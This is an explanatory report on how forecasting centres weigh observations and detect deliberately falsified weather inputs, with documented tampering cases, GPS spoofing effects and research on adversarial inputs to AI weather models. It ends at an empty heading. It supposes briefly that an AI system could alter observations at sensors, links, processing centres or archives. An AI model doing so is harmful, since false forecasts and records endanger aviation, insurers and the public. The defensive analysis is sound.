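# Detecting deliberately corrupted inputs to critical forecasting systems

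## What observations does a forecast depend on, and where could they be altered?

A weather forecast is a calculation of how the atmosphere will develop from its present state, which nobody can measure completely. Forecasting centres estimate that state several times a day from tens of millions of measurements, called observations, such as the temperature at an airport, the air pressure on a ship, or the microwave radiation that reaches a satellite. Storm warnings, flight plans and decisions about power grids depend on these forecasts. The centres have long run automatic checks for errors because instruments fail and messages arrive garbled.

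Detecting corrupted inputs is the narrower problem of noticing that someone has changed observations on purpose. Grid operators face it too, because they estimate the state of an electricity network from meter readings. Engineers worked out much of the theory of undetected false data for that case. Weather services now run AI forecasting models every day, and Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, computed small input changes that made a leading AI model predict extreme weather with no basis in the true data. An AI system could also do the tampering.

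### From a thermometer to a storm warning

Suppose an automatic weather station measures 17 °C. It sends this reading, along with humidity, pressure, rainfall and wind, to the national weather service, which shares the data with other countries through the information system of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather. Readings from the sea travel in much the same way. According to the Data Buoy Cooperation Panel's *DBCP-41 Meeting Report No. 72* (2025), all of Australia's weather buoys share their data in real time over the Global Telecommunication System, WMO's long-standing network for such messages.

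The reading then arrives at a forecasting centre, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that produces global forecasts. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, describes what happens there. The centre already has a first estimate of the present weather from its previous short-range forecast, called the background. The computer calculates the background value for the station and subtracts it from the reading. The difference is called the departure. Data assimilation then combines the background with all the observations into one estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, called the analysis. The forecast model starts from the analysis and steps forward in time.

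ECMWF's member states receive the resulting forecast, and their national services add local observations and their own expertise before deciding whether to warn the public of a storm. The forecaster who signs the warning looks at a map of predicted winds. The 17 °C reading is one of millions of numbers used to produce that map, quite possibly from another country, and the map doesn't show it separately or indicate whether it was false.

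### The sources and their shares

WMO coordinates the observing system, but the instruments belong to many national and international agencies with "different funding lines, allegiances, overall priorities and management processes" (WMO, *Global Observing System (GOS)*). Most of the counts below come from WMO's *How does the observing system work?*. The drifting buoy figure and the land stations' reporting intervals come from WMO's *Observation components of the Global Observing System*, which dates from about 2017.

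| Source | Number | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Land stations | about 16,300 | temperature, humidity, pressure, rain and wind, at least every three hours and often hourly |
| Weather balloons | more than 1,000 launch sites | temperature, humidity and wind up to 30 km, usually twice a day |
| Ships | more than 1,000 volunteer vessels | much the same as land stations, plus sea temperature and waves |
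| Drifting buoys | about 1,200 (around 2017) | more than 27,000 sea temperatures and about 14,000 pressure reports a day |
| Aircraft | 40 airlines | more than 700,000 observations of temperature and wind a day |
| Satellites | about 400 for Earth observation, 31 of them geostationary | radiation and other signals from which centres infer temperature, humidity, wind and cloud |

Satellites supply most of the observations used in forecasts. Modigliani and colleagues report that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control, most of them from about 90 satellite instruments. The excluded observations include good data, because centres thin out dense satellite measurements that largely repeat one another. EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite agency, put the satellite share of the observations that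 enter forecasts at more than 95 percent in 2026, while Imgrund and colleagues give nearly 90 percent. On either figure, all the world's thermometers, balloons, ships, buoys and aircraft together supply about a tenth of the data or less. The 700,000 daily aircraft observations would make up only about 1 percent of ECMWF's 60 million.

The number of observations of a given type is a poor guide to how much they affect the forecast. In *A comparison of observing system experiments*, Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF (2026) reran the centre's forecasting system for two three-month periods in 2022 and 2023, leaving out one class of observations at a time, and measured how much worse the forecasts became. In the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, forecasts worsened most without the non-satellite data. In the Southern Hemisphere, which has far fewer stations, they worsened most without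 satellite microwave measurements. Removing either class made a five-day forecast from ECMWF's AI model about as accurate as a forecast for five days and six hours had been with all the data.

Non-satellite observations are a small share of the total, but they strongly influence forecasts where stations are dense. Centres also use balloon, station and aircraft measurements as a reference for finding the biases of satellite instruments, so an error in a surface or balloon measurement can affect forecasts beyond its own location.

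The experiment also suggests that the system works well with missing data, since removing a whole class of instruments reduced forecast skill by only hours. It handles false observations less well because of the arithmetic of data assimilation.

### How data assimilation weighs a reading

Data assimilation combines observations with an earlier forecast, called the background, because observations alone cannot describe the weather at every point on the globe (Dance, 2025). The background fills the gaps with information that the model has carried forward from earlier observations. Both have errors, so data assimilation weights each according to how large its errors usually are.

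For a single temperature at a single place, the calculation fits on one line. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the background's error, meaning its typical size, and σ_o that of the observation's error. The squares of these are the error variances. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the best linear estimate weights each value by the inverse of its error variance:

analysis = (background/σ_b² + observation/σ_o²) / (1/σ_b² + 1/σ_o²)

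The same formula in a second form shows what the departure does:

analysis = background + w × departure, where w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

If the background is 17 °C and the observation is 22 °C, each with an error standard deviation of 1 °C, the departure is 5 °C, the weight w is one half, and the analysis is 19.5 °C. If the thermometer is right, the estimate has moved halfway towards the true temperature. But the formula doesn't depend on where the observation came from. If the true temperature was 17 °C and someone falsified the reading, the analysis is still 19.5 °C, which is 2.5 °C too warm.

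The false reading also makes the analysis look more certain. The error variance of the analysis is 1/(1/σ_b² + 1/σ_o²), which is one half in this example, so the nominal error standard deviation falls from 1 °C to about 0.7 °C. If the reading had been missing instead, the analysis would have stayed at the correct value, 17 °C.

Forecasting centres therefore have to catch a false value before this step, by rejecting observations with implausible departures, or during it, by giving such observations less weight. Afterwards the forecast model receives only the 19.5 °C and cannot recover the two numbers it was calculated from.

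The analysis depends strongly on the weights. If the observation error is 2 °C instead of 1 °C, w falls to one fifth and the analysis to 18 °C. If the background error is 2 °C and the observation error is 1 °C, w rises to four fifths and the analysis to 21 °C. Uncorrupted readings from nearby stations also dilute a false value, which limits the effect of a single corrupted station in a dense network. For example, if three other thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors of the same size and each reads 17 °C, the analysis is the plain average of the background and the four readings, or 18 °C.

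Operational systems solve the same problem for the whole globe. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), looks for the atmospheric state that best fits both the background and the observations over a 12-hour period while remaining consistent with the physics of the atmosphere. According to *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations, the system took in more than 20 million observations in each such cycle and produced an analysis with 137 levels and a horizontal spacing of about 9 km. The system accounts for correlations in background errors between nearby places and between variables, so a temperature departure at one station also shifts the temperature estimate for places nearby and, to some degree, the estimates of pressure and wind.

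The effect also persists over time, because the model produces the next background from the current analysis. A false value that goes undetected therefore influences the background used to check the next observations. Uncorrupted readings usually pull the estimate back over the following cycles, but a region with few instruments has fewer such readings.

### Four kinds of error

Some kinds of error fit the formula's assumptions better than others. Random error is the ordinary scatter in an instrument's readings. At a true 17 °C, a thermometer might read 16.8 °C one time and 17.3 °C the next. The variances in the formula describe this scatter, and its effect shrinks as more readings are combined.

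Systematic error shifts readings in the same direction every time. A badly calibrated thermometer might always read half a degree too warm, and averaging a thousand of its readings does not remove the error. Centres estimate such offsets and subtract them, which meteorologists call bias correction. A gross error is too large to be part of the instrument's normal scatter, for example a misplaced decimal point, a failed sensor, or a ship report with the wrong position. The formula handles gross errors badly because it weights the reading as if the instrument were working properly, and much of quality control exists to keep these errors out.

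Corruption is a deliberate change to observations, and it can be of any size. A falsified value may be as obvious as a gross error, persist like a bias, or fall within the random scatter. A forecasting centre often cannot tell from the value alone whether someone altered it or the instrument was broken. The distinction may not matter for that day's forecast, because the centre should leave the value out in either case. It matters a great deal for what the centre does next, because a technician can fix a broken thermometer, but a person who has altered one reading may alter others and may have chosen the error to pass the centre's checks.

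### Which AI models are in operation, and what they start from

AI forecasting models learn from past weather instead of using the equations of physics, but so far they have mostly changed the last part of the chain from observations to forecast. ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) daily since 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It put version 2 of AIFS into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). One variant makes a single forecast, and the other makes an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. ECMWF had tentatively scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of the year.

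The AIFS starts from an analysis that the physics-based system produces. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, 4D-Var first assimilates the observations, and the AI ensemble forecast starts from the result. ECMWF also used no observations to train version 2 of the ensemble. Models of this type learn from analyses and from reanalyses, which are consistent reconstructions of past weather. The usual reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5.

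The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also launched an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, in December 2025 (Shi, 2026). NOAA built it on Google DeepMind's GraphCast and tuned it on data from its own assimilation system. GraphCast and the AIFS work only on complete grids of weather variables, as Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) point out in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme. Data assimilation has to turn scattered station reports into a grid before such a model can use them. NOAA also runs an AI ensemble, which takes its starting states from the agency's physics-based ensemble. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, another product combines 31 forecasts from each ensemble.

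For all of these models, a corrupted observation goes through the same checks and weighting as it does for a physics-based forecast. If it passes, both kinds of forecast start from the same corrupted estimate, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the inputs were sound.

The AI models seem somewhat more sensitive to what the analysis contains. When Bormann and colleagues withheld non-satellite data, microwave measurements or infrared measurements, forecast errors generally grew by a larger percentage in the AIFS than in the IFS, and by at least twice as much for winds high over the tropics. They suggest that errors in the starting state show more clearly in a model with smaller errors of its own, and that an AI model can do badly on inputs that differ statistically from its training data. The second effect appeared when ECMWF prepared the 2026 upgrade of the IFS. The new analysis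 was more accurate, but AIFS forecasts made from it were at first worse. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes the changes in training that followed. The AIFS was still more accurate than the IFS overall in the lower atmosphere, and its lead there was larger than the accuracy it lost through the extra sensitivity.

Some newer models take in observations directly. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* presents WeatherNext 3 as the company's flagship operational model. It reads live images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and updates its forecast every hour. Google also trained it against measurements from surface stations. At least part of its input therefore bypasses a weather centre's data assimilation, so any protection for those images must come from other checks.

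ECMWF's own project of this kind, AI-DOP (for direct observation prediction), was still in development in 2026. ECMWF has begun work on a real-time version that could support a future operational system, and has carried over quality-control tools from 4D-Var. Bormann and colleagues report that, in early tests, withholding observations degraded AI-DOP's forecasts by up to a hundred times as much as it degraded those of the IFS, though they think different training could reduce the problem. These tests used a very early version and involved missing data, so they don't directly show how falsified data would affect forecasts. They do suggest that systems without an analysis will not automatically tolerate problems in the observing network as well as today's systems do.

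### Where a change could enter, and who might make it

Falsifying the inputs to a forecast requires access at one of four general points. The sensor is the most exposed. Stations and buoys stand unattended for months, and people do interfere with them. Ecuador told the Data Buoy Cooperation Panel of two acts of vandalism in 2025 that damaged equipment and caused data loss. Such damage is easy to notice, but an altered reading looks like any other. Altering one sensor's readings has a limited effect, however, because the sensor measures only one place.

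Transmission covers every link between the instrument and the forecasting centre, including those from satellites to the ground and between countries. Processing centres combine data from many instruments, so a change there could affect far more of the input than a change at any one station. These centres also have the strongest defences. ECMWF divides its networks into separate security zones and relies on several layers of protection, according to Mahendran and colleagues.

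The last point where data could be altered is the archive of stored observations and reanalyses. Changes there would not affect today's forecast, but they would affect AI models later trained on the record. Mahendran and colleagues consider this impractical because it would only influence future models and because changes to a record as well documented as ERA5 would be easy to detect. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for a system that retrains continuously on recent data.

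People with a motive to alter observations differ in what they want and what they can access. A fraudster wants money, and forecasts move prices in farming, energy and commodities trading. Sometimes the payoff may depend on one recorded number, as in the suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at a Paris airport. An official may want a record that looks better than the truth, and may be authorized to handle the instrument or the data, so the access itself would not stand out.

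A state could alter many more observations, because states run the satellites. Of the satellites that contribute to global data assimilation, Imgrund and colleagues count 49 operated by the United States, 14 by Europe and 3 by China. They raise the possibility that an operator might falsify its own data to harm another country. Mahendran and colleagues call such manipulation "not unthinkable" at a time of hybrid warfare, but stress that it would take great expertise and sustained effort, and that as of early 2026 nobody had observed an attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical work.

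An AI system could act for any of these people or without instructions from anyone, but it would still need access at one of the same four points. Three of them are computer systems or the links between them. Only the sensor requires someone to be physically present, at least when it has no network connection.

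## Which cases of tampering with weather and air sensors are documented?

Courts in the United States and China have convicted people of tampering with rain gauges and air-quality monitors, and French police are investigating suspected tampering with a sensor at a Paris airport. A bet, an insurance payment or an official's reputation depended directly on the sensor's reading, so none of the people involved needed to change a forecast.

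### Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, April 2026

Polymarket is an American website where people bet on events, including a city's highest temperature on a given day. Euronews (2026) reported that the site settled its Paris temperature bets using a single sensor owned by Météo-France, the French national weather service, near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport. Because only the day's highest reading counted, a rise lasting a few minutes could decide the bet.

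Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the readings, based on data from the station. The recorded temperature jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, each time reaching the day's high. On 15 April it reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Relative humidity falls when air warms without gaining moisture, so the drop is consistent with real heating of the air around the instruments, but it doesn't show what heated the air.

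Other reports differ on the details. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim for CNN, puts both peaks at 22 °C, while The Independent gave 21 °C for the first and 22 °C for the second. Euronews dated the second anomaly to 19 April, probably by mistake, since that was the day Polymarket stopped using the sensor. These differences don't much affect the case for tampering, because all the reports describe readings well out of line with the weather.

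The winnings were modest. On 6 April a recently opened account staked $735 on a high of 21 °C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. The same account made another $2,200 by betting that the high would not be 18 °C. For 15 April, NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a $119 bet on a high above 18 °C that earned a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake. A return that large means the market price implied a probability below 1%. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical size, and the trader later deleted the account.

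The Independent put the successful bets on the two days at $34,000 in total. Euronews reported a profit of almost €30,000 for 6 April alone, but that is close to The Independent's figure and may be the total for both days. Insurance Journal found that all bettors together put about $1.4 million into the two contracts, and each contract attracted more than twice the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month. The volume doesn't show how many people knew in advance, because a strange reading could itself have attracted bets.

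People outside Météo-France drew attention to the anomalies. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike because Paris had averaged about 18 °C all afternoon. They flagged the second nine days later. Polymarket traders and independent meteorologists discussed the anomalies on a French weather forum and questioned the results of the bets. Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist, also reported the data to the service. His company certifies parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses an agreed value, without proof of loss. He was already watching the station closely because the company has clients at the airport.

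The best evidence against a natural cause was that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, which the analytics firm Bubblemaps found and NPR reported. Hallali described the pattern to DL News as "a sharp, isolated jump at a single station in the early evening". Forecasting centres automatically make the same kind of comparison between neighbouring stations, which they call a buddy check.

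But a broken sensor can also produce a jump that nearby stations don't record. Infoclimat's Sébastien Brana told reporters that the association had at first suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem. The timing suggested tampering, because the spikes came just when they could decide a bet, and some traders had made unlikely bets that paid off. Météo-France then sent technicians to inspect the station. It said that "physical findings on one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data had led it to file a complaint with the airport police, but it hasn't said what the technicians found. It declined to answer further questions from Insurance Journal, so it is unclear whether its automatic checks had flagged the readings before outsiders did.

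The complaint alleges, in the language of computer crime, "alteration of the operation of an automated data processing system", but this wording doesn't show whether someone interfered with the sensor physically or through a network. Forum users suggested a hairdryer or a lighter, and newspapers repeated the idea, but it remains a guess. Investigators have not publicly identified a culprit or connected any of the winning traders to the sensor. The established facts are that the station recorded the spikes, that several accounts profited from them, and that Météo-France found enough evidence at the instrument to go to the police.

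The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. The French gambling regulator, ANJ, issued the latest official statement, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), on 17 July. It wrote that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentioned no arrest or charge.

The regulator, ANJ, had ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket the day before, on the legal ground of promoting illegal gambling. It cited the weather bets as a sign that some wagers on the site appeared to be rigged. Polymarket had barred trading from France since November 2024, but ANJ found that people were getting around the restriction and that the site still showed its live odds to French visitors. ANJ also objected that Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, which makes it harder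 to trace a winning account in the sensor case to a person.

A spokesperson told Reuters that the block will last as long as the regulator considers the site noncompliant (Kar-Gupta, 2026, *France blocks access to Polymarket website*). On 22 July, Polymarket (2026) called the decision sudden and unilateral and said it would challenge it. The company had gone to court by late August, according to *Bloqué en France, Polymarket contre-attaque* (Bayard, 2026).

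Polymarket acted much sooner. On 19 April, four days after the second spike, it began settling Paris bets with data from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The bets still depended on a single location. Weather enthusiasts had noticed the first spike, but Polymarket kept using the original sensor until after the second, nine days later.

### Rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas, 2016 to 2017

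Rainfall insurance created a similar incentive on the American plains, with far more money at stake. The Colorado Sun (2024) describes a federally subsidized policy for growers of pasture grass and forage that pays based only on measured precipitation, not the condition of the grass. The government divides the land into squares 17 miles on a side, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer chooses two months of the season and a threshold, such as 80 percent of the long-term average, and gets paid if measured precipitation falls below it.

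The terms also limit what a farmer can lose. A policy costs about $200 for each $2,000 of possible payment, but the government covers roughly half of the premium, and the farmer doesn't owe the rest until the end of the season. A farmer whose grass has had plenty of rain can still collect a drought payment if the gauges don't record the rain.

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, two ranchers from Springfield, Colorado, and others covered, blocked or disconnected rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado. NOAA owned some of the gauges, and its National Weather Service operated them. By the end of June 2017, the group had collected about $3 million.

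The Colorado Sun and the prosecutors together name at least five towns in the two states, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair tickets, but no published account gives the exact number of gauges tampered with. The ranchers had to tamper with so many because the policy drew on several stations spread over a large area, whereas one sensor had been enough in Paris.

In the winter of 2016 and the spring of 2017, weather experts following the region saw a pattern that was new to them. On many of the days when storm clouds gathered over the plains, the gauges underneath recorded no rain. Each gauge contains a small bucket that tips when it has collected a hundredth of an inch of water, and each tip sends an electrical signal. If no signal comes, the record shows no rain. The ranchers' home county gets only 16 to 17 inches of rain and snow a year, so a zero there was suspicious only when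 other evidence showed that a storm had passed over the gauge.

On New Year's Day 2017, a US Geological Survey crew found a disabled gauge in Syracuse, Kansas, during a routine check. Reports followed from Coolidge in February and from La Junta and Springfield in March. The damage was easy to see on site, but weather service staff looked for a technical explanation. Jennifer Stark, who ran the service's regional office in Pueblo at the time, told The Colorado Sun that perhaps the gauges were not working as they should. "It really did not occur to me or any of our staff" that people were responsible, she said. She had never seen another case in her 31 years at the service.

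The weather service did not know why anyone would damage its gauges until insurance investigators provided a motive. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Agriculture had noticed warning signs in the insurance data and contacted the weather service early in 2017. Someone from the crop insurance programme then visited the Pueblo office, and the two sides compared what they had seen. The insurance side had found suspicious policies but needed to know how the rainfall figures could be wrong, which the damaged gauges explained.

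Jagers's son covered the Springfield gauge in March 2017 and returned after the storm to find the cover gone. He later told investigators that he had assumed someone had noticed. According to prosecutors, the conspiracy still continued until June.

It then took years to prove who was responsible. A payment was poor evidence of guilt, because other farmers with policies in the same squares could have profited from the false drought without knowing it was false. Investigators went through insurance policies and old court disputes over subsidies. In 2021 they approached Jagers's son, who agreed to record a conversation with another suspect and then gave the recording device away.

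A former farmhand of Esch's, who had helped to obstruct gauges, became the official whistleblower in a civil suit that began in December 2020. The farmhand told the government that the scheme dated back to at least 2010 and had continued after 2017. This account calls for caution because the farmhand had extorted money from Esch for years and stood to receive a share of whatever the government recovered, but the details in the whistleblower filing matched what the ranchers later admitted. Prosecutors looked into the years before and after 2016 and 2017 but faced statutes of limitations, so the longer history is unproven. If it is true, people falsified official rainfall data for about six years before the weather service noticed.

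Both ranchers pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay $3.1 million in restitution. Without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas, they also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the civil claims, for a total of $6.6 million. The farmhand had died by then, and about $500,000 of the money went to the farmhand's estate.

The incentive to tamper has grown since then. Farmers insured 98 million acres under this kind of rainfall policy in 2018 and 291 million in 2023, an agricultural economist told The Colorado Sun.

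### Air-quality monitors in Xi'an and Linfen

In two Chinese cities, the people who tampered with air-quality monitors included environmental protection officials. Like weather stations, these monitors stand in public places, report automatically, and feed a national record, which the authorities use to judge local performance.

The Xi'an case dates from 2016. China Economic Review's *China jails seven over false pollution data* reports that a court in the city jailed seven people for more than a year each in June 2017. Two headed district branches of the environmental protection authority, and two headed monitoring stations. The court found that the branch heads had ordered staff to falsify data and had obstructed the air intakes of monitors so that the monitors recorded less pollution. The reports of the verdict don't state how the authorities discovered the tampering, how many monitors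 it affected, or how long it lasted.

Much more is known about Linfen, a city in the coal-mining province of Shanxi. Its level of sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal, rose above 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre four times in January 2017, and the city drew national criticism. Two months later, the head of its environmental protection bureau ordered an official to find ways to "beautify" the data, according to *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018). The people who tampered with the monitors were promised 3,000 yuan a month, about $460, and received masks, hats and helmets to hide their identity, even though the order came from the official in charge of the city's air.

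The interference lasted from April 2017 to March 2018. Zou reports that the police counted more than 100 instances, while Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* gives the environment ministry's later figure of nearly 100. Either figure works out to about two instances a week.

In March 2018 the China National Environmental Monitoring Center told the ministry that Linfen's readings were abnormal. The ministry sent an inspection team, which found that people had tampered with the monitoring systems at six stations. Shine refers to "the city's six monitoring stations", which suggests that the tampering reached every station in the city's official network. That would make it harder to detect by comparing stations than the tampering in Paris, because if several stations gave false readings on the same day, their agreement would have made the readings look more credible.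 It would therefore be useful to know what looked abnormal to the national center, but that information is not public.

A court in the nearby city of Jinzhong convicted 16 people in May 2018, about two months after the alarm. Five of them, including the former bureau head, received prison sentences of six months to two years, and the other 11 received four to six months in a detention house. Despite the falsified data, Linfen ranked last of 169 Chinese cities for air quality in the first half of 2018.

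Ma Jun, who directs an environmental research institute in China, told Zou that stricter assessment puts more pressure on local environmental departments and is the main reason for such behaviour. On this view, stricter assessment causes some of the falsification that then has to be detected. Betting and rainfall insurance similarly give people a new reason to interfere with instruments that previously interested mainly meteorologists.

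The Chinese courts convicted the defendants in both cities of damaging a computer information system, although the tampering in Xi'an, at least, was entirely physical. The courts treated a sensor as part of the computer system it feeds, as did the French complaint. Forecasting centres have good reason to do the same, because a false reading at the sensor arrives in a properly formatted message from a genuine station.

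### How the cases came to light

Linfen is the only one of the four cases in which published accounts credit the first warning to a monitoring organization's own review of the data. In Paris, the warning came from hobbyists, traders and an insurance specialist. In Colorado and Kansas, the weather service noticed that something was wrong, but insurance investigators explained the pattern. Physical inspection was important in these three cases because people used the unusual data to decide where to look, and the condition of the equipment then made an ordinary fault much less likely.

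| Case | Motive | Sensors | Duration | What gave it away | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Charles de Gaulle (suspected) | winning bets | one station | two evenings, 6 and 15 April 2026 | spikes missing at nearby stations, unlikely winning bets, physical findings at the instrument | investigation opened in May 2026; the regulator's July statement mentions no arrest or charge |
| Colorado and Kansas | crop-insurance payments | gauges in at least five towns | July 2016 to June 2017; possibly from 2010 or earlier | dry gauges on stormy days, visible damage, warning signs in insurance data | two ranchers jailed for two and six months; $6.6 million in payments |
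| Xi'an | lower pollution readings | not reported | not reported | not reported | seven people jailed for more than a year each |
| Linfen | lower pollution readings | six stations | April 2017 to March 2018, about 100 interferences | abnormal data noticed by the national monitoring centre | 16 people convicted, with terms of four months to two years |

The table is strongly biased because it can include only tampering that someone detected. It cannot show how common tampering is or how often it succeeds. Crude changes are overrepresented, since a jump of 5 °C in 12 minutes, or a gauge that stays dry under a storm, is easier to notice than a small change in keeping with the day's weather. Cases involving money are probably overrepresented too. Traders and insurers had their own reasons to examine the readings in Paris and Colorado, whereas few people would study an ordinary station whose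 readings nobody had bet on.

According to Zou, China began treating the falsification of environmental data to avoid pollution rules as a crime in January 2017, and before then offenders usually received administrative penalties. Earlier cases may therefore have left no court records.

A clean audit does not rule out sensor tampering. The US agency that oversees crop insurance told The Colorado Sun that its review of improper payments for 2022 found no errors related to fraud. But a payment based on a falsified rainfall total still matches the official record, so reviewers would have to check the measurements themselves to find this kind of fraud.

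None of these accounts shows that the tampering changed a weather forecast. The Paris case comes closest to a test because the jump on 15 April was as large as the false departure in the earlier worked example, but it is unknown whether any forecasting centre used the reading. If the station reported hourly or less often, a spike lasting minutes could have fallen between two reports, and a centre that received it might have rejected it.

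In Colorado and Kansas, the missing rain made the region appear to be in a severe spring drought, and Stark was concerned about the quality of the permanent record. The false readings in Linfen and Xi'an misrepresented the air residents were breathing. The danger at Charles de Gaulle was more immediate. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for takeoffs and landings, and that a mistake in the data "can be dangerous". The published accounts mention no aviation incident on either evening.

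## How has interference with satellites, navigation signals and weather-service networks affected data?

Radio interference works from hundreds of kilometres away, whereas in most of the documented sensor cases someone stood next to an instrument. It has put false positions into aircraft weather reports, cut off the tracking of weather balloons and reduced the number of satellite soundings over Eastern Europe. Most of it seems to come from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles rather than to affect weather data. An intrusion into a weather agency's computers also interrupted its satellite data, but there is no public evidence that the intruders changed any observations.

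### Why weather data depend on satellite navigation

An observation consists of a measured value, a position and a time, and the forecasting centre uses the position and time to look up the background value. If a correct temperature arrives with the wrong position, the centre compares it with the background for another part of the world and calculates a false departure.

Airliners in the AMDAR programme (Aircraft Meteorological Data Relay) automatically send temperature and wind reports, with a position and time from the aircraft's own systems. A newer source, called Mode-S, uses the replies that aircraft send to air traffic control radars. As de Haan, de Jong and colleagues (2025) explain in *EMADDC*, a data centre in the Netherlands turns these replies into more than 55 million wind observations a day over Europe. It calculates the wind by subtracting one motion from another:

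wind = motion over the ground − motion through the air

Suppose an aircraft flies east at 200 m/s through the air and 220 m/s over the ground. The difference is a tailwind of 20 m/s. If interference lowers the reported ground speed to 190 m/s, the same subtraction gives a headwind of 10 m/s. A 14 percent error in ground speed reverses the calculated wind because the wind is a small difference between two large numbers.

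Mode-S reports have some protection against false times because the radar or receiver on the ground adds the timestamp. In data from air traffic control, the radar also determines the position. Other receivers take the position from the aircraft's own broadcast, which relies partly on GPS.

Weather balloons carry sensors for temperature and humidity, but wind is calculated from the balloon's changing GPS position as it drifts with the air. If the GPS signal is lost, the sensors keep working but the wind data is missing. Some instrument models also calculate pressure from GPS height.

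Radio occultation uses navigation signals to measure the atmosphere. The sounder on Europe's newest polar weather satellite tracks signals from Galileo (European), GPS (American) and BeiDou (Chinese) as they pass through the atmosphere, according to EUMETSAT's *Metop-SGA1's first instrument becomes operational* (2026). How much the signals bend depends on the atmosphere's temperature and humidity, and forecasting centres use the bending to estimate both.

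Jamming drowns out a navigation signal with noise. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), an air traffic industry paper, defines it as interference that only interrupts or degrades the service and isn't designed to mislead. Jamming mostly causes missing data, although a receiver with a degraded signal may report a poor position instead of none. Spoofing causes false data by supplying a false signal. The receiver calculates a wrong position or time from that signal and reports it as usual.

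### Misplaced aircraft and balloons

On a flight from Africa to Europe, the positions in an aircraft's weather reports jumped from the Red Sea to the South Pacific, then returned to the correct route over the Mediterranean. WMO (2025), which published the track in its newsletter on aircraft observations, thinks spoofing was the cause. It also reports false positions and times around the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the Middle East and the far eastern Mediterranean.

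The team that runs Europe's aircraft programme is looking for better checks "to prevent more of these erroneous data from being released to users", so some false reports had already passed the programme's own checks. Forecasting centres run further checks before using a report, and WMO doesn't mention any effect on a forecast.

WMO also gives no estimate of the share of reports that interference misplaces, but the number of spoofed flights gives a rough idea of the exposure. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, reported 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024 and listed the aircraft clock among the affected systems. The share of weather reports affected could be much smaller or larger than the share of flights, because only some aircraft send AMDAR reports and a long flight may cross an area of interference in minutes.

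*Global Mode-S aircraft winds improving low latitude forecasts*, a December 2025 poster by Ingleby, maps the typical size of ECMWF's wind departures from the background at about 12 km altitude between October 2024 and January 2025. Some points in Eastern Europe have large departures, which Ingleby attributes to GPS jamming. But a large departure alone does not prove jamming, because the map also shows large departures south-east of Iceland, caused by an intermittent problem that has since been resolved, and in parts of the tropics, where thunderstorms and a shortage of other wind data make the background less reliable.

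The aircraft data were still valuable. When ECMWF added Mode-S winds from outside Europe in the same trial, its 12-hour wind forecasts fitted AMDAR measurements up to 8 percent better in the tropics. ECMWF has used the global data operationally since May 2025, and aircraft now rank second among observation types in their estimated effect on its 24-hour forecasts. Discarding all aircraft reports from the affected regions would protect against spoofing but would also remove a lot of good data.

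Weather balloons have had both kinds of trouble. The Finnish Meteorological Institute releases two a day at Sodankylä in northern Finland. Jyri Heilimo, head of its space centre there, said that "positioning has been lost a few times", according to The Barents Observer's *Finland suspects Russia jams GPS signals vital for weather balloons*. Staff could notice this loss of data because the tracking stopped.

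Ieropoulos (2024) concluded in *The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East* that weather balloons were reporting spoofed positions near Beirut. Ieropoulos collected balloon transmissions with a small radio receiver and combined them with data from the public tracking map SondeHub. Balloons in the region normally come down over the Mediterranean, but a tight cluster appeared around Beirut, first on 18 November 2023. The evidence is one author's observation of a pattern on a map. The study did not measure any effect on forecasts or show whether the weather services that launched the balloons passed the false positions on.

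### Missing soundings from space

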